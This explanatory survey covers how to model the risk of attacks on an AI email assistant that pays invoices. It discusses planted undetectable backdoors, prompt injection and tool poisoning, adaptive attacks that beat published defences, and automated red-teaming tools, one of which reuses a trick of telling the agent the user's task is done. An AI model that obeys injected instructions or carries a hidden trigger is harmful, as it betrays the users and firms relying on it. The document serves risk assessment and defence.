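Concentration alone doesn't guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes might be concentrated in the same place. Pal and colleagues prove that one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the image classes they measured were highly concentrated, but they consider it generally intractable to check whether real classes are also far enough apart. Pal and colleagues' proof also provides no general method for building the classifier, so a good defence could exist without anyone being able to find it.

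Theory goes further for some simpler problems. Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, study the prediction of a number from inputs spread fairly evenly over a cube, when the true relationship is smooth. The best achievable worst-case error is, up to a constant factor, the sum of the error without an attack and a term that grows with the size of the perturbation. Attacks change the order of the error only when the perturbation exceeds a critical size, beyond which the second term dominates. A risk model could use a result of this form because it gives harm as a function of the attacker's strength, but nobody has shown that an email assistant's task is smooth in this sense.

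### Planted backdoors

A firm that buys a model has to trust whoever trained it. The trainer could plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave on inputs with a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases the buyer has no practical way to detect the backdoor.

"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives a way to plant a backdoor in any model that the buyer can only query. The trainer adds a hidden check for whether the input's fine details contain a valid digital signature. With the secret key, the trainer can sign any input by changing it slightly, and so choose the model's answer. The buyer can't forge a signature, and therefore can't find even one input on which the model differs from a clean one.

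If the buyer can also inspect the weights, the proof covers only two simple kinds of network, in which a single layer computes random features. The trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Anyone who could tell the tampered numbers from honest ones could solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The same method produces a classifier that looks exactly like a robust one but has an adversarial example for every input.

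Researchers have since tried to cover more realistic networks. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), one extension covers arbitrary networks and language models but relies on a cryptographic tool that remains impractical. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) presents a guarantee for modern image models. In a test on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the trigger made the network classify ships as trucks 93% of the time, while overall accuracy fell from 94% to 91%. A buyer with a clean copy of the network might notice that drop, but on a set of blood-cell images, accuracy stayed at 98%.

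An attacker who can only contribute training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model learns the trigger rule from these examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it through the same training, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's and defender's success rose together, and when the rule was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, however, and Kaneko acknowledges that an attacker can make those hard to obtain.

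It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this by adapting an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers correctly except on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. Repeating this with fresh values of u and taking the majority answer makes errors very rare, even if the program gets x + y itself wrong. The proofs for machine learning require the true labels to follow a simple pattern, such as a nearly linear function or a shallow decision tree, and the labels in a task like email fraud detection probably don't.

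The firm's threat model assumed that nobody had tampered with the weights. In the cases these theorems cover, the firm cannot confirm this by inspecting the model, so it has to base any probability it gives the assumption on what it knows about the supplier.

### Existing and findable

An attack that exists may still be hard to find. Every encrypted file has a key that opens it, but this isn't alarming because cryptographers know how much work it takes to find the key. The theorems about prompts and filters show that an attack exists, but not how hard it is to find one for a model in real use. Ball and colleagues prove that harmful prompts are easy to produce, but only for the model they constructed. For the firm's assistant, all these theorems are compatible with a success rate of 3%, 0.1% or one in a billion, so they cannot give the probability that a risk model needs.

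*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies networks that begin with a fixed random layer that compresses the input, and whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances very much. It proves that every such network, whether or not its trainer was honest, gives almost the same output for some pairs of different inputs. A dishonest trainer can plant a secret vector that produces, for any input, a different input with almost the same output. If the lattice problems that underlie the newest encryption standards are hard, no efficient algorithm can find even one pair with outputs this close, either in an honestly trained network or in a backdoored one without the secret.

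For this one type of attack, an analyst could reasonably enter a success rate close to zero for anyone without the secret. By contrast, standard attacks easily find ordinary adversarial examples on undefended networks. Even a planted backdoor may give its owner no advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in one of the 2022 constructions, an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides.

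### Randomized smoothing

Guarantees approach the problem from the other side, by ruling attacks out. One that works for large image classifiers comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The method adds random noise to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common answer. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the most common class has probability pA under this noise and the runner-up has probability pB, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

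R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values are 2.326 and −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.653, or about 1.16.

When an attacker shifts the image by δ, the distribution of noisy copies shifts with it but still largely overlaps the original distribution, and the proof depends on this overlap. At worst, the probability of the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ) and that of the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖/σ). These become equal when ‖δ‖ reaches R.

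The guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works inside, so the network's size doesn't matter. But the user has to estimate pA by sampling, which makes the guarantee highly probable instead of certain and limits the radius R. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, the user can be 99.9% confident only that pA exceeds about 0.99993. With σ = 0.5, that limits R to about 1.9.

A radius of 1.16 covers only small changes if an attacker alters every value in an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it covers a change of about 5/255 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image. The standard test allows 8/255, which can amount to an L2 norm of 1.74. On a 224 × 224 photograph, the radius covers a change to every value of less than one of the 256 brightness levels.

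The certificate gives a risk model an upper limit on the success rate of attacks within the radius. If the model classifies 60% of a large, representative set of images correctly with a certified radius of at least 1, attackers who stay within a radius of 1 can succeed on at most about 40% of such images.

### Formal verification

A verifier tries to prove, without adding random noise, that a network behaves correctly on every input in a region. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) note in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that this problem is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, the most common simple type. In the worst case, the running time of known complete methods grows exponentially with the size of the network.

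Practical tools calculate a range that is certain to contain each output. Simple versions produce ranges that are too wide. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, then adds the results. The answer is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. A tool that treats the two intermediate results as independent gets −4 to 4. Better tools track how intermediate results depend on each other. If the range is still too wide to settle the question, they split the input region into smaller pieces and repeat the calculation on each.

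*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the main comparison of these tools, an annual competition. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The organisers allowed at most six hours for each set of problems, on machines with no more than 24 GB of graphics memory. The sets included problems about VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though the tools could not necessarily solve all of them.

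Vorobyov and Ilyushin computed guaranteed output ranges for a network with about a billion weights and only one hidden layer by dividing the work between two processors. They also obtained a complete proof for a deeper image classifier, a ResNet trained on the CIFAR-100 photographs. A network's size alone is therefore a poor guide to what a tool can verify, because depth and the size of the input region also matter.

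Many of these proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested tools that check the network's actual code, including the rounding. The tools reached their limit at about 64 to 512 neurons. Rounding also complicates the competition, where Ladner and colleagues found that software details may determine whether a counterexample very close to the boundary counts as valid.

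The number of possible inputs is a further obstacle for language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that a verifier that can only query a model may, in the worst case, have to try every text up to the chosen length. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵¹ texts of ten tokens. Verification becomes feasible only if a compact rule describes the permitted inputs, and an attacker's emails won't follow such a rule.

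### Attackers who ignore the certificate

A certificate covers only a stated class of attack, and real attackers can use others. Someone who puts a large sticker on a stop sign, or photographs it from an odd angle, can easily exceed an L2 radius of 1.16 while leaving the sign readable to a person. The probability of harm then depends on how often attackers go outside the class and how successful those attacks are, which the proof does not cover.

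A certificate can also be correct but useless. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that a dishonest trainer can corrupt a model's answers for a chosen input and all inputs near it. Randomized smoothing would then certify that the wrong answer is stable.

To certify the firm's invoice assistant, someone would have to define a set of emails and a property that the assistant must satisfy on all of them. "Don't pay invoices that we don't owe" is the right property, but no formula over the words of an email captures it. A guarantee for emails that differ from known ones by a few letters would be easier to state, but a fraudster could get around it by writing a new email.

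### Differential privacy

Theory comes closest to giving a risk model its input in the protection of training data. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, is a property of the way a model is trained. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set S of possible trained models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

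Here ε and δ measure privacy loss, not perturbations. Developers usually meet the condition by limiting each record's effect on the weights and adding random noise at every training step.

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a patient's record was in the training data. Any method of attack answers "yes" for some models and "no" for others. Let S be the models for which it answers "yes". The probability of a "yes" when the record was there is the true positive rate, and the probability when it was not is the false positive rate. The definition then gives

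true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

Under differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker who wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of the people whose records were not used will correctly identify at most 2.72% of the people whose records were used.

The same inequality limits the theft of secrets. If one record contains a random six-digit code, an attacker who has never seen the model will guess it with a probability of one in a million. With the same ε and δ, access to the model raises this to at most about 13 in a million. Suppose an attacker makes one guess at each of 2,000 such codes, and each correct guess costs $5,000. The expected loss is at most

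2,000 × 0.0000127 × $5,000 = $127

The limit from differential privacy fits into the formula for expected loss more neatly than any other result here. It holds even if the attacker knows the weights and every other training record, has unlimited computing power and uses a method nobody has thought of yet. It holds because the developer chooses the noise and knows its exact distribution. A comparable guarantee against jailbreaks or false invoices would need an exact description of language or fraud.

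Differential privacy puts an upper limit on an attack's true positive rate, but that limit is sometimes very high. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so at a false positive rate of 1% the limit is far above 100% and rules nothing out. Lowering ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate. The guarantee also weakens when a secret appears in several records. If a phone number appears in ten records, e^ε becomes e^(10ε), which is about 22,000 for ε = 1, and δ grows as well.

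Differential privacy limits poisoning for the same reason, because an attacker who alters one record can hardly change the probability of any outcome. It doesn't protect information that a model reads while in use. EchoLeak extracted data that Microsoft's assistant could read at the time of the attack, so adding noise during training would not have prevented it.

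## Incomplete lists of possible attacks

Differential privacy limits even attacks that nobody has thought of. The firm has no such guarantee for its invoice assistant, so it has to list the ways an attack could succeed and estimate how likely each is. Engineers in other industries have used such lists for fifty years, and have had to decide what to do about what the lists omit.

### Fault trees and event trees

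A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to its causes. Suppose the event is that the assistant pays a false invoice because of a hostile email. The email has to get past the firm's filter, and then the assistant has to either obey a hidden instruction or mistake a forged invoice for a real one. The analyst joins these causes with "and" and "or", and gives each a probability. Say that 30% of hostile emails get past the filter, and that once inside, a hidden instruction works 6% of the time and a forged invoice 4%. If every email tries both tricks and they work independently, the chance that at least one works is

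1 − (0.94 × 0.96) = 0.0976

and the chance that a hostile email leads to a payment is 0.3 × 0.0976, or about 2.9%.

An event tree starts with an initial event and follows it through each safeguard that might stop it. Of 2,000 hostile emails a year, 600 get past the filter, and about 59 of those lead to a payment. If staff recall half of these payments in time, the firm loses the money about 29 times. Touzet and colleagues explain that analysts often combine the two methods, using fault trees to work out how likely each safeguard in an event tree is to fail.

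Both methods require the analyst to list the failures in advance. Suppose the assistant also reads staff calendars, and outsiders can send invitations that contain instructions. The email filter doesn't check invitations, and the calculation gives this route a probability of zero because neither tree has a branch for it. Better data on emails would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the omission.

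*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of analysis to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident and was the first large-scale use of both fault trees and event trees. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis told the Commission that nobody can prove such trees complete. The group thought analysts should instead give reasonable assurance that whatever they had left out would add little to the risk.

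Nuclear analysts call the remaining doubt completeness uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about failures missing from the model. The Commission's guidance, NUREG-1855, distinguishes failures that analysts know about but have left out from failures nobody has thought of. For a known omission, analysts can make a deliberately pessimistic estimate and, if the result is large, add the failure to the model. They can't do this for an unknown one, so engineers rely on safety margins and several layers of protection.

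This approach is harder to apply to attacks on machine learning. Engineers can divide a power plant into pumps, valves and generators with known failure rates, but *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that a neural network is hard to divide this way. Attackers also look for routes missing from the list. The better a firm defends the listed routes, the more reason attackers have to try others, so the share of harm from unlisted attacks may grow.

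### Lists of attacks already found

The obvious sources for a list of attacks are public taxonomies, such as NIST's and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. These largely record attacks that people have already carried out or demonstrated. No theory lets anyone predict the missing attacks in the way that chemists predicted undiscovered elements from gaps in the periodic table.

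Published lists of attacks also disagree with one another. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares its own taxonomy of prompt injections with 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes. It finds that NIST's taxonomy, MITRE ATLAS and the lists of OWASP, a software security organisation, share little beyond the distinction between direct injection, in which the attacker is the user, and indirect injection, in which the attack arrives in other material. An analyst who switched from one list to another would get different branches for the same assistant.

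Damianakis and Psounis tried to make a more complete list by starting from how a model handles text. They describe six decisions a model makes before it acts, such as working out where a piece of text came from and whether it is an instruction. Each of their six classes of attack interferes with one of these decisions. This gives some reason to expect broad coverage, but they present that coverage as a hypothesis that new attacks could refute. The taxonomy covers only attacks with readable instructions, so it leaves out imperceptible changes to images.

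Several important attacks were added to the lists only after the systems they affect were in use. OpenAI opened its language model GPT-3 to outside developers in 2020, but prompt injection became widely known only in September 2022, when Riley Goodside demonstrated it publicly and Simon Willison named it. OWASP ranked it first in its 2023 list of risks for language model applications. A careful fault tree built in 2021 would probably have had no branch for prompt injection.

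In November 2024 Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to outside tools. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but the user may never see. Damianakis and Psounis class this as a familiar kind of attack through a new channel. That classification makes sense in a study of how attackers write injections, but a firm that filters only its email needs to list tool poisoning separately.

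Some attacks on AI agents contain no hostile text. In July 2026 the firm Manifold Security reported that any other extension in a user's browser could forge a click and make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's email, documents and calendar. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), the assistant never checked whether the click was real. An analyst who had listed every known way to word an injection would still have missed this flaw.

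Developers sometimes find new attacks before criminals do, but not always before release. OpenAI had already released its Atlas browser when its own automated red teaming (attacks on a system with its owner's permission) uncovered a new class of prompt injection. The company updated the browser's agent in response.

### Estimating the unlisted share

Statisticians have a method for estimating how much a list leaves out. I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's, and ecologists use it to judge how many animals belong to species they haven't yet seen. For attacks, the Good–Turing estimate is

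chance that the next find is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen once ÷ total finds

Suppose a red team has made 500 successful attacks on the assistant and sorted them into families, and ten families contain only one attack each. The estimated chance that the next successful attack belongs to a new family is 10 ÷ 500, or 2%, because each of those ten attacks would have been new to a team that had found only the other 499.

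The 2% is a share of future finds, so the firm can't use it to work out how many families are missing. There could be one, or hundreds of very rare ones. The figure is also rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error is about 0.61/n for n finds. With 500 finds, that is a typical error of about 3.5 percentage points, although the error is likely to be smaller when few families have been seen only once.

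The estimate also depends on what counts as a family. If the red team sorted its 500 attacks into six broad classes, each class would probably contain several attacks, so the estimate would be zero. If it counted every different wording as a separate family, the estimate could be 100%.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this kind of estimate to fuzzing, which tests software by automatically feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. He ran a popular fuzzer on six open-source programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more testing, even though the fuzzer used earlier results to choose its next inputs. However, they cover only what that fuzzer could eventually find, and someone who attacks the software another way may find something else.

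This limitation is more serious for the firm. The proofs behind Good–Turing assume independent draws from one fixed distribution, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) explains. But attackers learn from failure. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a phisher whose first 100 failed attempts shape the 101st. If half of all successful attacks next year come through calendar invitations, which the red team never tried, at least half will be new to the firm, but the red team's estimate would still be 2%.

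There is evidence that attackers and testers try different kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis studied LLMail-Inject, a public contest to attack an email assistant, and found that contestants favoured kinds of attack that standard tests underrepresent. The attacks that testers prefer may also be easier to resist. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) compared six kinds of injection. The kind closest to those in earlier tests was among the three least successful under every defence except one, which stopped nearly all attacks.

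New test cases can also raise the measured success rate of attacks. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks on one version of Llama succeeded in 5% of 40 existing cases and 25% of 40 new ones. For GPT-4o mini, the rate rose from 0% to 45%. The new cases also differed in their tasks and in the attackers' goals, so new kinds of attack may not account for the whole increase.

### Many copies of the same attack

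The Good–Turing estimate can also mislead when a red team keeps finding the same kinds of attack. Suppose its successful attacks grow from 500 to 5,000, and all the additional ones are rewordings from families it had already seen several times. The estimate falls from 2% to 0.2%, although the team has tried no new kinds of attack.

Automated red teams seem to do something like this. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a November 2026 study in which researchers at universities in Canada, China and Sweden tested two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small language model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282.

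The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions with three attacks that neither had been trained on. Against the most successful attack, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), while the version trained on RL-Hammer's failed on 11 (27.5%). The larger collection led to the weaker defence in three of the four setups tested.

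The researchers at least partly blame repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse that trick on other tasks. Both tools have checks meant to force variety, but these measure differences in wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), the paper that introduced RL-Hammer, acknowledges that such tools learn to exploit these checks. RL-Hammer did so by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the November team's measure, both collections stopped gaining much coverage early in training.

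The gap of eight tasks out of 40 came from a single setup and could be due to chance, and the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The two collections also came from different tools, so they differed in more than size. The experiment shows that a larger collection can produce a weaker defence than a smaller one, but not that adding attacks to a given collection makes a model worse.

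Some evidence supports that stronger claim. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added automatically generated attacks to a model's training. The added attacks clustered around two templates, and the success rate of an unseen family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper also cites Anthropic's report that training early versions of a model to recognise injections in tool output made them more likely to follow instructions hidden in text that users pasted in.

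Repetition may be a general tendency of automated attackers. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce AdvGRPO, an earlier study that reported that attacks became less varied when an attacking model and a defending model trained against each other. According to Damianakis and Psounis, OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, also collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender. However, *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that its attacks looked very diverse to the researchers who read them.

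One remedy is to reward the attack tool for varying its technique instead of its wording. The November team's system, PIPETTE, gives the tool extra credit for a working attack that uses a new technique, and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average on AgentDojo, a common test for agents. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

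AutoPI writes an injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques in the PIAtlas taxonomy and reworks those that fail. Against one open model, it found working attacks for more than 90% of the taxonomy's 34 broader techniques, while no rival tool exceeded 65%. Measuring coverage this way is an improvement on counting successes, but nobody knows what share of possible attacks PIAtlas contains.

### Starting from the system or the harm

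Wisakanto and colleagues propose building the list from the system's properties instead of from past attacks. Assessors review its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can access and do, and the areas of life it could affect. They ask how each property could lead to harm, alone or combined with others, and whether the system is good or bad at the task. They trace the paths forwards from the properties and backwards from the harms, and express likelihood in broad bands, such as powers of ten.

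The method was designed for much larger harms than invoice fraud, but the firm could borrow the idea. It knows that the assistant reads email and calendars, keeps a memory and makes payments, and it can ask who outside the firm could influence each of these. It would then find the calendar route, and perhaps the risk of false entries in the assistant's memory, before anyone had demonstrated either attack. The firm might still miss properties of the assistant that it doesn't know about, such as an ability to read encoded text. Wisakanto and colleagues stress that tests can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one.

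A different advantage of working backwards from unacceptable outcomes is that there are usually far fewer of them to list than attacks. Stealing money through the assistant requires a payment, however the attacker deceives it. A payment limit enforced by separate software therefore also limits losses from deceptions that nobody has listed, provided the attacker can't bypass that software. This approach seems the most useful response to incompleteness for the firm, because it doesn't require a complete list of attacks.

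It works less well when a harmful action looks like a legitimate one. *Beyond Instruction Override* tested attacks that changed the details of an action the agent was supposed to take. Progent, a defence that restricts which actions an agent may take, only reduced the attack success rate from 17.0% to 15.4%. CaMeL, a stricter defence, reduced it to 1.3%, but the agent then completed only 13.3% of its ordinary tasks. The firm would face the same difficulty if a fraudster changed the bank details on a real supplier's invoice. The firm might also forget an outcome, for example by protecting its money but not the confidential emails the assistant can read.

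Some omissions will remain, so Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer in the risk estimate, but its size is hard to choose. If the firm expects 60 successful attacks a year from known families and trusts the Good–Turing figure of 2%, it should add about 1.2 attacks to the estimate, costing roughly $6,000. This buffer is reasonable only if attackers search in the same places as the red team. Otherwise the firm has no statistical basis for choosing a buffer of $6,000 over one of $600,000.

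Without a buffer, though, the total is likely to be too low. Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop where experts warned that many current risk models may in effect give only lower bounds, because they cover a fraction of the possible scenarios. Such a model can still help the firm compare two filters, but it is much weaker evidence that the risk is below an acceptable limit.

The firm can also calculate how large the unlisted losses would have to be to change its decision. The assistant saves $500,000 a year, and known attacks cost $300,000 a year at a success rate of 3%. Unlisted attacks would have to cost more than $200,000 a year to make the assistant a bad investment, which means more than 40 successful attacks at $5,000 each. If an unlisted attack got around the payment limit and cost $50,000 each time, four successful attacks would cancel the remaining benefit.

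## Measuring how often attacks succeed

The firm can measure how often the attacks on its list work. A red team can send the assistant hostile emails, count how many lead to a false payment and divide by the number sent. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attack trials that achieve the attacker's goal. Developers and researchers publish many such rates, but tests of a single model can give rates from 0.05% to 27%.

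### What the rate depends on

A success rate applies only to a particular attack, budget, set of goals and judge of success. The budget, here the number of attempts allowed, is easy to overlook. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, July 2026) reports results from a benchmark of hidden instructions, in which attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The firm's formula multiplies the chance of success per email by the number of emails. At 0.2%, the expected loss is $20,000 a year. An analyst who entered the 15-attempt figure by mistake would get $200,000.

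A model may resist attacks with one goal and not another, so a red team that only tries to steal passwords will learn little about attacks involving false invoices.

The judge decides what counts as success. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) recorded whether a web-browsing agent went to the attacker's page, whether it interacted with that page, and whether it did what the attacker wanted, such as downloading a malicious file. Some earlier studies counted a single click as success. In many tests the judge is another language model, which makes mistakes. If 10 of 1,000 attacks really succeed and the judge wrongly counts 1% of the failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 2%, twice the true rate.

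Even with a perfect judge and a very large sample, a test measures only the attacks it includes. If 3% of the red team's emails succeed, a better attacker with the same budget might manage 50%. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on vulnerability, if vulnerability means the success rate of the best attack the budget allows. For the same reason, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

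Next year's losses could still be lower than the test implies, because most fraudsters may be less skilled than the red team. To estimate its expected loss from the measured success rate, the firm also needs to know who will attack it and how hard they will try.

### A test with no successes

Suppose the red team sends n emails and none of them works. If the emails are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the probability of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

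(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If none of n trials succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate p is about 3/n. This limit is the value of p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or equivalently n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. The right side is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p is about 3/n. For 1,000 trials with no successes, the limit is about 0.3%.

The firm would need about 100 clean trials to rule out a rate of 3% at this level of confidence, and about 3,000 to lower the limit to 0.1%. A single success raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so one false payment in 1,000 trials gives a limit of 0.47%.

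The limit holds only for attacks drawn in the same way as the tester's. Willison describes a public challenge in which people made 6,000 attempts to extract a secret from an email agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a few added rules against acting on emails. Nobody succeeded. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.05%, or one successful attack a year for the firm. But the attempts were probably not independent, since contestants could adjust a failed message and send it again. The contestants were also trying to get a secret rather than a payment, and professional fraudsters may be more skilled or more patient. Willison thinks the way developers train their models has made injection much harder, but still advises against deploying systems in which it could cause irreversible damage.

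The upper limit can be much higher when many trials repeat the same technique. Suppose the red team's 1,000 emails consist of 50 techniques, each in 20 wordings, and all the wordings of a technique succeed or fail together. The firm then has only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 6% instead of 0.3%.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many published tests are static, meaning they use a fixed collection of known attacks. Designers often build a defence around similar attacks, so it tends to do well on these tests. An adaptive attack, which the attacker adjusts to the defence being tested, is a much harder test.

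*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, using static attacks or general-purpose ones not tailored to the defence. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to beat it and let that attack adapt to its results. They used three automated methods and human attackers, and checked the successes by hand because automated judges can be fooled. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the defences.

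Two of the defences rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Static attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, static attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. MELON relies on a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker did not know about the check and 95% when the attacker did.

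Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Together, the contestants beat every challenge. On a selected subset, they beat 100% of the scenarios and an automated attack beat 69%. The contestants' results are for the whole group, so they don't give the chance that one person or one message would succeed. Contestants found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching, but a risk modeller can't turn those counts into rates without knowing how many attempts failed.

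One automated method gave the attacker 32 sessions of five tries on each test case. Nasr and colleagues also assumed plentiful computing power, because they wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much work it would take. A rate of 95% therefore means that the attacker eventually found something that worked in 95% of cases, not that 95% of ordinary hostile emails would get through. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attacks.

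The firm probably faces both kinds of attacker. Suppose that 1,980 of its 2,000 hostile emails are mass mailings that succeed 1% of the time. The other 20 come from fraudsters who have perfected their message on a copy of the assistant, and succeed 95% of the time. The expected loss is

(1,980 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.95) × $5,000 = $194,000

A firm that relied on the static test would apply its 1% success rate to all 2,000 emails and expect to lose $100,000, but the 20 adapted emails nearly double that loss.

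How many fraudsters could do this depends on the feedback they get. When Nasr and colleagues tested filters, their automated attacker saw the filter's confidence score after each try. A fraudster who emails the firm sees only whether the money arrives, but one who can buy the same assistant can practise on it in private.

Attackers may not need much practice. In tests from November 2026, Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker at most ten rounds of feedback on each of 360 deceptive web pages. The attacker knew how each defence worked but had no access to its weights. The attacks achieved their final goal an average of 91.87% of the time against agents that see only screenshots (across ten defence configurations) and 91.99% against agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links (across 11 configurations). Attacks that had beaten one agent also worked on others without further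 adjustment. However, the feedback could include the defence's explanation of its decision, an advantage that a criminal might not have.

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that many defences for image classifiers seemed to work only because they obscured the gradient, which standard attacks use to decide how to change an image. Attacks adjusted to the defence could still fool the classifiers. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tests of language model defences were worse than tests of image classifier defences had been a decade earlier.

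### The computation an attack needs

A count of queries is a crude measure of effort, since one query can take far more computation than another. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer, and report it in trillions (TFLOPs). For each attack on each model, they set a limit of λ queries and calculate

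R(λ) = share of trials that succeed within λ queries

C(λ) = average computation per trial, counting each trial until it succeeds or reaches the limit

Plotting R against C as λ rises to ten gives a risk-compute curve. The computation needed for 50% success is the smallest C(λ) at which R(λ) reaches one half. It counts as infinite if fewer than half of the trials succeed within ten queries.

The tests covered models of up to 8 billion parameters and 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. Each test was repeated ten times. One of the three attacks uses the model's gradients and so needs access to its weights. Another has a second language model rewrite the request after each failure, and the third uses ready-made templates. The table gives the TFLOPs needed for 50% success, with the success rate within ten queries in brackets.

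| Model | Gradient-based | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |
| Tulu 3, after the first stage of fine-tuning | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
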